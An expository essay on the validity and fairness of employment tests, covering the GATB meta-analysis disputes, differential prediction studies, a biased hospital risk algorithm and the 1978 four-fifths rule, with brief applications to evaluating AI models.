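The case for the extension rested on validity generalization, which DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) describe as a type of meta-analysis. It statistically pools many studies and is used to determine whether a test predicts job performance regardless of the setting. Until the 1970s, most psychologists thought that a test's predictive power depended on the setting. A test might have a correlation of 0.45 with performance in one factory and 0.05 in another that did similar work, so employers seemed to need a new study for every workplace.

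Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued from 1977 onwards that chance explained much of this disagreement. Suppose a test's true correlation with performance is 0.25 everywhere, and each study measures 75 workers, about the average in the older GATB research. The standard error of a correlation is roughly

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1) = 0.9375 / √74 ≈ 0.11

About 95% of the studies will then find a correlation between 0.04 and 0.46. One employer will conclude that the test is useless and another that it is excellent, although it works equally well for both. About four in ten studies will not reach statistical significance. Schmidt et al. (1993) complained that believers in local studies had missed this point and wrongly assumed that significance tests dealt with it.

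Schmidt and Hunter's method averages the correlations, giving larger studies more weight, and then subtracts the variance expected by chance from the variance observed. In the older GATB studies, the correlations for the cognitive score had a standard deviation of 0.15, or a variance of 0.0225. Sampling error accounts for about 0.0119 of that, just over half. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10. Analysts then adjust for differences in how reliably the studies measured performance and how narrow their range of workers was, and treat the remaining spread as real. If even the low end of that spread is well above zero, they conclude that the test's validity generalizes.

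The GATB's larger studies support the argument about chance. Across all 755 studies in the Employment Service's database, 52% of the correlations for the cognitive score fell between 0.11 and 0.30. Among the 33 studies with more than 300 workers, 85% did.

However, a standard deviation of 0.10 around an average of 0.25 still puts about one job in ten below 0.12. The method also describes only the kinds of job that researchers have studied, so it can't show how the test performs in other kinds of work.

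### The fall in the GATB's validity

A committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, examined all this in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor. Hunter had analysed 515 studies of 38,620 workers, nearly all from before 1972. The committee also had 264 newer ones, which covered almost as many people. The National Academies' chapter *GATB Validities* reports these average correlations, before any corrections:

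| Score | Older studies | Newer studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Perceptual | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Psychomotor | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The committee checked several explanations for the fall. In both sets, 83% of studies measured job performance, mostly through supervisors' ratings, and the rest measured results in training, so the newer studies hadn't switched to a harder outcome. The newer studies covered a different mix of job families, but correlations with job performance had also dropped within each family that had enough data. Range restriction was slightly milder in the newer studies, which should have raised their correlations. The newer studies also included more workers from minority groups, for whom the test was somewhat less predictive, but the committee calculated that this could explain only a small part of the difference.

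Some people argued that the newer studies were worse because researchers had done them in a hurry and had combined workers from many employers, whose supervisors might have had different standards. The committee tested the second point on 174 studies for which it had the raw data. Calculating correlations separately for each employer gave essentially the same average as combining the workers.

The committee called the drop a mystery. Jobs may have come to need less manual skill, but that would hardly explain the fall in the other scores, and the military's ASVAB had not shown a similar decline. The committee had no written reports for the newer studies, so it couldn't look for flaws in how researchers had carried them out. An undetected flaw remains possible, but it would have to affect many studies at once.

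### Hunter's estimate and the committee's

Hunter's corrected average for the cognitive score was 0.47, while the committee's figure for the newer studies was 0.22. Part of the gap comes from lower correlations in the newer data, but much of it comes from two corrections.

To correct for random error in supervisors' ratings, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60, which raises the correlation by 29%. The committee preferred 0.80, which raises it by 12%. The GATB studies didn't provide good evidence for either figure. Most studies that reported reliability had asked the same supervisor to rate people twice, about two weeks apart, so supervisors could remember their first answers. Only four had compared different raters.

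The other correction, for range restriction, requires knowing the spread of scores among applicants, which the database did not include. Hunter treated the entire American workforce as the applicants for each job and estimated its spread by pooling everyone in the studies. The committee objected that highly educated people rarely apply for minimum-wage jobs, so real applicants vary less than the whole workforce. It agreed that some restriction must exist but made no correction because it had no data on the size of the restriction.

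The committee calculated that Hunter's two corrections together increase a correlation with job performance by 61%. They raise an observed 0.20 to 0.32, compared with 0.22 under the committee's approach. Across all 755 studies, the committee settled on an average correlation of about 0.30, with roughly nine in ten jobs between 0.20 and 0.40.

Gottfredson thought the committee's assumptions were skewed to make the test look weak. She had a point about range restriction, since the committee's correction of zero was almost certainly too small. But Hunter's assumption about applicants was implausible, and the Employment Service had used his estimate to promote the programme.

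The committee accepted validity generalization in general. In the National Academies' *Central Recommendations*, it concluded that the results from the 500 jobs would roughly apply to the kinds of jobs the Employment Service typically handled. It was less confident about the other 11,500 jobs in the economy. Knowledge of how they compared with the studied jobs was limited, and the committee gave this as one of its reasons for asking the service to tone down its claims.

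The committee also doubted that the test would stay valid once people's jobs depended on it. The GATB had so many questions that nobody could finish, so a coach could raise scores just by telling applicants to fill in all the remaining blanks in the last minute. The military introduced three new forms of the ASVAB every four years, and the committee wanted regular new forms of the GATB too.

### How within-group scoring began and ended

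A dispute about race had led to the review. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower average scores, and the Employment Service feared that employers would avoid a test that exposed them to discrimination claims. In 1981 it gave states tables that ranked people only against others in the same group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else). The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* gives an example in which a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70.

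Applicants weren't told about this. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a highly critical magazine article, describes a man who took the test in Virginia in 1989. According to his handout, a score of 50 meant he had scored higher than 49% of test takers nationwide.

The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 as discrimination against white applicants, and the Employment Service agreed not to expand it until the committee had reported. The committee recommended keeping some form of adjustment. When a test predicts only modestly, many people who score badly would have done the job well, and a group with lower average scores contains more of them. The estimate of validity therefore affected the argument about race. Under one of the committee's methods, the adjustment removes 1 − r² of the average gap, where r is the test's validity. That is 91% of the gap if the validity is 0.3 and 75%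 if it is 0.5.

Congress settled the matter in the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, which banned employers and job centres from adjusting employment test scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

### From 0.51 to 0.31

The argument about range restriction continued after the programme ended. For decades psychologists quoted 0.51 as the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance. That was Hunter's estimate for jobs of medium complexity, from his analysis of the older GATB studies. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* points out that this may make structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, the strongest predictor.

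Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, trace the change to flaws in how earlier meta-analyses corrected for range restriction. Most of the studies they covered were concurrent, meaning that they tested existing staff. Employers had usually hired those staff by some other method, so there was little reason to expect much range restriction on the new test.

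Suppose a company hired the top 10% of applicants based on an interview and later gave its staff a reasoning test. If interview and test scores correlate at 0.3, the test scores of all applicants would spread only 1.04 times as widely as those of the staff, and correcting for the difference would barely change the result. If the company had hired the top 10% based on the test itself, the applicants' scores would spread 2.4 times as widely. Earlier analysts often took the amount of restriction they found in the few studies that reported it and applied it to all the others.

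Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged this reasoning in the same journal, in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. The conclusion does depend heavily on how closely the old hiring method correlated with the test. If the correlation is 0.7 instead of 0.3, the ratio in the example rises from 1.04 to 1.30. Employers may also have required a degree, and weak workers may have left before the study; either could narrow the range further. Other critics said that the revision relied on too many subjective decisions and ignored differences in job complexity, and that downgrading cognitive tests was premature.

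Sackett and his co-authors answered that they support the correction whenever a study has information about its applicants. They object to borrowing a figure from other studies when nobody knows how the employer hired its staff. This seems to me the right rule for missing data, though it tends to produce estimates that are too low. The true figure for the older studies is probably somewhat above 0.31, but the case for 0.51 depends on a spread among applicants that nobody measured. In 2024 a team led by Sackett analysed studies from this century and got 0.22, so the old studies may also be a poor guide to today's jobs.

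### Whether validity fades with experience

Averages like these can also hide changes over a worker's time in the job. The idea that what makes someone good at a job changes with experience is called dynamic criteria by psychologists. For example, a reasoning test might predict who learns to use a sewing machine fastest, while dexterity or motivation matters more two years later.

Charles Hulin, Rebecca Henry and Sharon Noon pooled studies with repeated measurements in 1990 and found that validity usually declined over time. Gerald Barrett and two colleagues replied in 1992 that much of this evidence came from students' grades and laboratory tasks, so it might not apply to jobs. Schmidt, Hunter and two co-authors had already studied 1,474 soldiers in four Army jobs in 1988 and found that those with higher ability scores kept their advantage through about five years of experience.

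The GATB data are mixed on whether validity is lower in studies of more experienced workers. The National Academies committee checked this across 755 studies, whose workers averaged 5.5 years' experience. Validity had practically no relationship with experience for the cognitive and perceptual scores (correlations of 0.03 and 0.00) and a weak negative one for the psychomotor score (−0.16). But these figures compare different groups of workers in different jobs, and those who did badly may already have left. Following the same people for several years would be a much better test, and an employer who wants to use a score to predict long-term performance should probably do that.

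### One AI model in many settings

A general-purpose AI model has the GATB's problem on a larger scale. Its developer might evaluate it carefully in a few dozen settings, while customers use it in thousands. Evaluating every use separately would be slow, and results from small local studies would differ by chance, as the GATB results did.

Validity generalization is a reasonable way to decide when existing evidence is enough. Suppose a model completes an average of 80% of tasks across 40 customer-service deployments. After subtracting sampling error, the developer estimates that true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If those rates follow a bell curve, about nine in ten similar deployments will have success rates above 74%. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the cutoff falls to 61%. A company that needs at least 70% could reasonably rely on the existing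 evidence in the first case, but should run its own study in the second.

The calculation works only if the new deployment resembles the old ones. It should use the same model version with similar instructions and tools, and its users should have similar requests and standards. Evidence about answering billing questions at one phone company will probably carry over to another, but it is much weaker evidence about medical advice, or about the same model once it can issue refunds. Zhao and Wei make this point about recruitment, where completing search tasks does not show that an AI agent picks good employees. A local study is also worthwhile when rare failures could do serious harm, because an average success rate is little help in predicting them.

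Local results shouldn't simply replace the general ones, either. Suppose the company tries 50 of its own tasks and the model completes 60% of them. The best estimate lies between 60% and the general figure of 80%, depending on how much success rates vary across deployments. If their standard deviation is 5 points, the estimate is about 73%, and if it is 15 points, about 64%. Unlike an employer with only 50 workers, the company can also get more data by running the model on several hundred more tasks. The main cost is usually having people check the results.

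Counting independent studies is harder with AI than it was with the GATB. Even Hunter's 515 studies included 24 pairs that measured the same workers against two different outcomes, so the Employment Service's database counts them as 491 studies. AI evaluations overlap far more. Ten versions of a model may have been trained on mostly the same data and have the same weaknesses, and one LLM judge may grade all of them. If the errors in any two of the 40 deployments have a correlation of 0.3, the average of all 40 is about as precise as the average of three independent ones.

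Shared errors also make results look more consistent than they should. If a lenient judge adds 10 points to every deployment's success rate, the 40 results will still agree, and in the usual calculation, that agreement will count as evidence that good performance generalizes. So a developer needs some evidence with different sources of error, such as human graders, tasks written by someone else, or customers' own records of whether the problem was solved.

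Old evidence needs checking as well. The Employment Service learned that the GATB's validity had fallen only because researchers kept running studies, and the National Academies committee insisted that the Service continue them, even for jobs it had already covered. A developer should likewise repeat some evaluations in familiar settings when the model or its users change, as well as testing in new ones.

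The committee also feared that if every job centre relied on the GATB, people who did badly on the test would never be sent to any employer, however well they might have worked. It therefore recommended that every centre keep another route for applicants who chose not to take the test. Similarly, when many companies use the same AI model, its mistakes can repeatedly affect the same people. A success rate of 80% could mean that everyone has an occasional problem, or that a fifth of users get bad service wherever they go. A developer can tell which is true only by following users across deployments.

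## A hospital risk score that meant different things for Black and white patients

Averages can hide differences between groups as well as between individuals. Since the 1960s, employment researchers have checked tests for differential prediction by comparing the later performance of people from different groups who had the same score. In 2019, researchers made the same kind of comparison for an algorithm that American hospitals were using to choose patients for extra care. The scores looked fair when the researchers compared them with patients' later costs, but very unfair when they compared them with patients' illnesses.

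### The Cleary test

The standard check comes from *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966), a study of Black and white students at three racially integrated colleges. Cleary called a test biased for a group if its predictions for members of that group were consistently too high or too low. At two colleges, she found no significant difference in how SAT scores predicted Black and white students' results. At the third, the scores predicted better results for Black students than they achieved. Her method became standard after she published it in a journal in 1968.

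The test uses the regression

Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG

where Y is the outcome, X is the score, and G is 0 for people in one group and 1 for people in the other. If b2 and b3 are both zero, one line describes everybody. If only b2 differs from zero, the groups have different intercepts. Their lines are parallel, and at every score one group does better by the same amount. If b3 differs from zero, the groups have different slopes. An extra point on the test then goes with a larger improvement in one group than in the other, so the gap between the groups depends on the score.

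In an example with invented numbers, an employer tests two equal-sized groups of workers, A and B, and later collects performance ratings out of 100. Workers who score X on the test have an average rating of 30 + 0.5X in group A and 26 + 0.5X in group B, so b2 is −4 and b3 is zero. Test scores average 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. If the employer fits a single line to everyone, it gets 23.6 + 0.58X.

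| Test score | Rating predicted by the common line | Average rating in group A | Average rating in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.6 | 55 | 51 |
| 60 | 58.4 | 60 | 56 |
| 70 | 64.2 | 65 | 61 |

The common line overpredicts for group B at all three scores and underpredicts for group A. Psychologists would say that the test is biased in favour of group B, in the narrow sense that the employer expects more from group B's members than they deliver. Group B still has lower scores, so an employer who hires the top scorers will hire fewer of its members.

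### Results from hiring and military tests

The largest body of evidence from civilian jobs comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* (1989) analyses 72 studies that each had at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers, with totals of 6,290 Black and 11,923 nonminority workers. The average correlation between test scores and job performance, usually measured by supervisors' ratings, was 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for nonminority workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less.

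The committee also compared the regression lines, because these correlations don't show whether the test over- or underpredicts. Two groups can have the same correlation even if one group's line lies far above the other's, and a correlation also depends partly on how much the people in a group vary. The slopes differed significantly in only 2 of the 72 studies, fewer than chance alone would produce on average. The intercepts differed significantly in 26 of the remaining 70 studies, and in 25 of those the line for nonminority workers was higher.

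A common regression line therefore tended to overpredict the ratings of Black workers. The median overprediction was 0.13 standard deviations for a Black worker with the group's average score, 0.05 for one scoring a standard deviation lower, and 0.18 for one scoring a standard deviation higher.

The military has far more data. In 1990 Congress's audit office complained that the ASVAB was a weaker predictor for women and minorities in technical jobs. In response, Wise, Welsh and colleagues (1992), in *Sensitivity and Fairness of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery*, compared 95,080 Black recruits with 281,063 white recruits, and 33,017 women with 249,712 men. They measured performance by final grades from Navy and Air Force training schools and scores on the Army's tests of job skills.

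White recruits did better than Black recruits with the same ASVAB score by about a tenth of a standard deviation. At that gap, about 46% of Black recruits with a given score would do better than the average white recruit with that score. At low scores, women did slightly worse than men with the same score, but the difference disappeared at high scores. The slope was steeper for women (0.71 against 0.61), so the ASVAB separated strong from weak performers somewhat better among women than among men.

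The direction varies. Wise and colleagues also describe an earlier study of six Marine Corps training courses in which women did better than their scores predicted, especially in traditionally female jobs such as clerical work, although its samples were small. Most of the outcomes in their own study came at least partly from written tests, and the ASVAB is also a written test. Among Marine mechanics, whom examiners watched doing real tasks, the difference between Black and white recruits ran in the usual direction but was not statistically significant, in a sample that included only 118 Black Marines.

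By the 2000s, most psychologists in the field accepted that the slope relating test scores to job performance rarely differs between Black and white workers, and that a single regression line for both groups, if anything, overpredicts Black workers' measured performance.

### The challenge to the usual finding

In *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (2010), Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce argued that the usual method would tend to produce both conclusions even if they were false.

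They argue that most studies are too small to detect a difference in slopes. Reviews of published validation research found typical samples of about 70 to 110 people. Even large studies can miss a difference if one group is small, the scores cover a narrow range or the ratings are unreliable. One analysis of GATB data found a correlation of 0.15 among 17,020 white workers and 0.10 among 1,212 Black workers. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 10% chance of detecting a slope difference of the size it observed. This kind of calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any nonsignificant result will look underpowered if the calculation treats the observed difference as the true one. But other evidence also suggests that small studies missed real differences. In the National Academies' 72 studies, the slope was steeper for nonminority workers in 47 and for Black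 workers in 25, a split that is unlikely to be due to chance.

They also argue that luck in test scores can make the intercepts differ, even if ability has exactly the same relationship with performance in both groups. Suppose that an applicant from each group in the invented example scores 60. A score well above a group's average is more likely to include good luck. If the test's reliability is 0.8, the best estimate of the group A applicant's true score is still 60, but for the group B applicant it is 58, because 60 is ten points above that group's average. This difference in true scores would explain about 1.25 of the 4 points between the lines.

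Aguinis and colleagues calculated how often this effect would lead researchers to report a difference in intercepts when ability predicts performance equally well in both groups. With a reliability of 0.8 and average scores one standard deviation apart, the false-alarm rate rises from the intended 5% to about 12% in a sample of 250 and 46% in a sample of 1,500. Larger samples make the problem worse because the small gap that measurement error creates becomes easier to detect.

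Whether this gap is an artefact depends on what someone wants to know. It can mislead a researcher studying the link between ability and performance. But an employer sees only the actual scores, and among people with the same score, the difference in later performance is real.

The 2010 paper had relied on simulations, but several replies used real data. Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, analysed records for more than 475,000 students and again found overprediction for Black students. Berry and Zhao (2015) directly addressed the problem with the intercept test and still found that ability tests overpredicted Black workers' job performance.

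The evidence about Hispanic workers is less settled. In 2020 a team led by Christopher Berry concluded that ability tests often underpredict their performance. Berry then co-wrote a rebuttal, *Challenging conclusions about predictive bias* (Sackett, Zhang and Berry, 2021), which found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on the corrections applied. The disagreement was partly about range restriction, which had also divided experts on the GATB.

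Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (2024), reanalysed the college data and reported differences in both slopes and intercepts. Aguinis had also found in 2016 that the differences varied between colleges by more than chance and other statistical artefacts could explain, although other researchers dispute how much that matters. On average, tests do seem to overpredict Black workers' measured performance by a small amount, but this may not hold in a workplace or for a test that nobody has checked.

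### When the ratings are biased too

All these comparisons depend on the outcome being measured correctly. If supervisors in the invented example rated everyone in group B four points too low, the two groups' true performance would lie on the same line, and the apparent overprediction would come entirely from the supervisors' error. This is criterion contamination that differs by group, and a Cleary test that uses those ratings can't detect it.

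The National Academies committee took this possibility seriously and cited a review of 74 studies. In those studies, white supervisors rated the average white worker above 64% of Black workers, while Black supervisors rated the average Black worker above 67% of white workers. Only 14 of the studies included Black supervisors. The GATB researchers had told supervisors that their ratings were for research only, but the review found that this made no difference to the racial gap.

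Prejudiced ratings probably don't explain all of the racial difference in measured performance. A second review compared ratings with more objective measures and found almost the same average correlation with race, 0.20 and 0.21 respectively. When the comparison was limited to direct measures of work, such as units produced or customer complaints, the correlation was 0.22 for ratings and 0.16 for the direct measures, so the ratings may be somewhat biased. Objective measures can also be unfair, for instance if managers give one group worse equipment or harder customers.

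### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The hospital algorithm also had a biased outcome, but here researchers had good independent data to compare it with. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial product that health systems used to find patients for "care management" programmes, which offer people with complicated illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

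The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments, medications, age and sex, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

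A Cleary test with cost as the outcome would have found little wrong with the algorithm. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

When the researchers compared the scores with health, they found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. A single regression line predicting illness from risk score for both groups would therefore have underpredicted how sick Black patients were.

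Both results could be true because American hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that patients may still struggle to get transport or time off work, and may distrust doctors or receive worse treatment from them. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

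To estimate the effect on admission to the programme, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of patients automatically identified by the hospital who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure shows the size of the disparity, but no hospital could have achieved it, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the algorithm made its predictions.

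A second experiment shows what a new algorithm could realistically do. The researchers trained three versions on two-thirds of the data, changing only the outcome each one predicted, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each version ranked in about the top 3% of risk.

| Outcome the algorithm learned to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
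|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the predicted outcome nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients but made the score modestly worse at finding expensive ones. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might still prefer to predict avoidable cost, and would find 50% more Black patients than with total cost. Hospitals need to know how much each patient would benefit from the programme, and none of these outcomes measures that exactly. For example, someone with five well-controlled conditions may gain less than someone with two uncontrolled ones.

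Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores.

### What happened after the study

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the algorithm's inputs and training method but had it predict a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The experiment used stored data, and when the article appeared, the improved version was still planned for a future product.

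Soon after publication, New York's health and financial regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to stop using it unless the company could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that required hospitals and insurers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Checking the inputs for race would not have exposed this algorithm's problem, because its developer had left race out.

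### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

The Cleary test checks whether people with the same score have the same outcome on average. Many people instead think fairness means that equally good workers should have the same chance of being hired, whatever their group. The National Academies committee illustrated the difference with a GATB study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters, whom it divided by whether they would have passed the test and whether they did well at work.

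Among carpenters who passed, 38% of Black workers and 13% of white workers did badly, so the test overpredicted Black carpenters' performance and looked biased in their favour. But among carpenters who did well, 50% of Black workers had failed the test, compared with 15% of white workers, so by this standard the test looked heavily biased against Black carpenters.

Correcting the predictions wouldn't remove this conflict. Take two groups of 100 applicants, again with invented numbers. In both groups, 80% of those who pass a test would do the job well, and 20% of those who fail would. Sixty people pass in group A, and 20 pass in group B.

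| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 56 | 32 |
| Good workers who fail | 8 of 56 (14%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Poor workers who pass | 12 of 44 (27%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

A pass or fail means the same thing for both groups, but a good worker in group B is more than three times as likely to fail as a good worker in the other group.

This follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who would do well (the base rate), v the share of those passing who would do well, m the share of good workers who fail, and f the share of poor workers who pass. Of the whole group, p(1 − m) are good workers who pass and f(1 − p) are poor workers who pass. Since v is the first number divided by the sum of both,

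f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and the same m but different base rates, their f must differ. The exception is a test that never passes a poor worker, which makes v 1 and f zero for both groups, but real tests are far less accurate than that.

Choosing between these standards therefore means deciding who should bear the burden of errors. Richard Seymour, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told the committee that the GATB was extremely unfair because it would reject so many good Black workers. The committee replied that he was wrong to call this underprediction, and that the same errors affect anyone with a low score. But it agreed that it was unfair to place most of the burden on groups that already suffered from discrimination, which was partly why it wanted to keep some adjustment of scores.

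Neither standard helps if the scores are checked against the wrong outcome. The hospital could have equalised error rates for Black and white patients who later became expensive, and it would still have overlooked Black patients who were very ill but received little care. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, which requires no outcome data, so it can reveal a gap between groups but can't show whether the scores are accurate.

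### What a monitor needs to collect

To run the Cleary test on a deployed system, a monitor needs each person's score, group membership, and outcome, with the outcome measured independently of the score.

The monitor needs the original scores the system produced when it made its decisions, along with the system's version and the cut-off. It also needs data on people below the cut-off, which the GATB and ASVAB studies mostly lacked. The hospital study was unusually strong in this respect because the hospital kept treating patients it hadn't enrolled in the programme.

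Data on group membership can be harder to get, since many developers avoid collecting it in order to seem neutral. But Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias only because patients had reported their race to the hospital. An organisation can store this information separately, so that auditors can use it without exposing it to the scoring system.

An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size in the ASVAB study, requires roughly 1,600 people in each group, and more if the groups' average scores are far apart. A gap of 0.25 requires about 250 in each. A company with only a few dozen people in one group can't conclude much from finding no significant difference.

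The outcome is usually the hardest part to measure. A blood test is a better measure of illness than a hospital bill because its result doesn't depend on how much the insurer paid, but patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer blood tests and fewer recorded diagnoses. The hospital's records may therefore have missed more illness among Black patients than among white ones, in which case the true gap was larger than the study found. Where possible, a monitor should measure the outcome for a random sample of people instead of relying on existing records. For a hiring tool, assessors who haven't seen the scores could grade samples of people's work.

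### When the system's decisions change the outcome

Even a well-measured outcome can mislead the people monitoring a system if the system has already influenced that outcome. Suppose 100 high-scoring patients each have a 40% chance of going to hospital, and a care programme halves that risk. If all of them join, about 20 will go to hospital, and the score will seem to have overstated their risk. If the developer then trains the algorithm on these records, it may score similar patients as low risk and stop recommending them for the programme that reduced their risk.

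The same effect can create a false difference between groups. Suppose two groups of high-scoring patients have the same 40% risk of hospital admission, but half of group A joins the programme and only a fifth of group B does. The admission rate will be 30% in group A and 36% in group B, and the algorithm will appear to underestimate group B's risk on a Cleary test. The actual problem is unequal enrolment, and changing the algorithm is not the obvious way to fix it.

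Decisions based on a prediction can also make it seem more accurate than it was. If police send more patrols to neighbourhoods that an algorithm rates as dangerous, officers will record more crimes there, including some they would have missed elsewhere.

Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this problem and ruled out a large effect of the programme on their health measures. Only 1.3% of their yearly patient records involved someone enrolled in it, too few to have changed the overall pattern much, although the programme might have mattered more among the highest scorers. A system that affects most of the people it scores needs a stronger check.

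At a minimum, the monitor should record who received which treatment and when, and use outcomes from before the treatment could have had an effect. If a programme has fewer places than eligible patients, the hospital can allocate some places by lottery and compare the outcomes of patients who did and didn't get in. The untreated patients' outcomes show whether the risk score was accurate, and the comparison shows how much the programme helped. Where a lottery would be unethical, the hospital can compare patients just above and just below an automatic cut-off, who should be almost equally ill. This works only if the cut-off changes who gets treated, and it provides no information about patients far from the cut-off.

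## The four-fifths rule in the 1978 US hiring guidelines

Selection rates are available as soon as an employer has made its decisions, unlike the outcomes that a Cleary test needs. In August 1978 four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), built a monitoring system around these rates in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer has to justify its procedure or change it. The Justice Department now considers this system unconstitutional, and the EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines.

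### Griggs and Albemarle

The legal basis is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined Black workers at one plant to its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began requiring new employees in every other department to have a high-school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. White workers hired earlier continued to do their jobs well without meeting these requirements.

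In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the company had broken the law, whether or not it intended to discriminate. The requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. This basis for liability became known as disparate impact.

In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court found a paper mill's validation study of its hiring tests inadequate. Shortly before the trial, the mill had hired a psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a concurrent validation study of 105 employees. Supervisors compared pairs of workers using a vague standard, and the tests predicted the supervisors' ratings in some groups of jobs but not others. Most of the workers studied were experienced, white and near the top of their career ladders, but the mill was using the tests to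 choose new workers for entry-level jobs. The Court also said that even if a test was job-related, workers could still win by showing that another procedure would serve the employer equally well with less racial impact.

### How monitoring triggers validation

The Guidelines turned these principles into a routine. For an employer with more than 100 staff, it goes roughly like this:

1. For each job, the employer records how many people of each sex and of several racial and ethnic groups apply and are successful.
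2. At least once a year, it checks the whole selection process for adverse impact on every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force.
3. If it finds adverse impact, it checks each step, such as the application form, test and interview.
4. For any step with adverse impact, it produces evidence of validity, changes the procedure to remove the impact, or finds another lawful justification.
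5. If the overall impact disappears, it keeps collecting data on each step for at least two more years.

If an employer doesn't keep records and employs fewer people from a group than would be expected from the labour market, the agencies may infer that its selection process has adverse impact.

Each job should be checked separately because combined figures can mislead. Suppose a company accepts 60% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 10% for office jobs, regardless of group. If 80 of 100 applicants from group A apply for warehouse jobs, 80 of 100 from group B apply for office jobs, and the rest apply for the other type, the company will hire 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. The combined impact ratio is 0.40, although both groups have the same selection rate for each job.

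An employer whose process has no adverse impact doesn't have to validate anything, which is the system's main weakness as a check on quality. The Guidelines only encourage such an employer to use valid procedures. The employer could choose applicants by lottery and, with enough applicants, would almost always have an impact ratio near 1.

Employers that do need evidence can't rely on a test's reputation, its publisher's advertising or testimonials from satisfied customers. They may borrow another organisation's study only if a job analysis shows that workers in both places do substantially the same main tasks. This is stricter than the validity generalization that the Employment Service used to promote the GATB. The Guidelines rely on professional standards from 1974, before Schmidt and Hunter began publishing their research on validity generalization.

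The evidence must also support the way the employer uses the test. If ranking applicants from the top has a greater adverse impact than a low pass mark, a study that justifies the pass mark may not justify the ranking. Even a statistically significant result may not be enough, because a tiny correlation can be significant in a study of thousands of workers. The agencies promised to look closely at employers who relied on such a correlation while excluding many more people from one group.

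### Keeping evidence current and looking for alternatives

The Guidelines are much vaguer about when a validity study expires than about how often to check selection rates. They say there are "no absolutes" and that the employer should consider the study's method and any changes in the job and the labour market. This flexibility makes sense, because a typing test may remain valid longer than a test of knowledge about particular software. But the employer has to notice that something has changed. The GATB's correlations fell within the same job families, and an employer who reviewed only job descriptions could easily have missed the decline.

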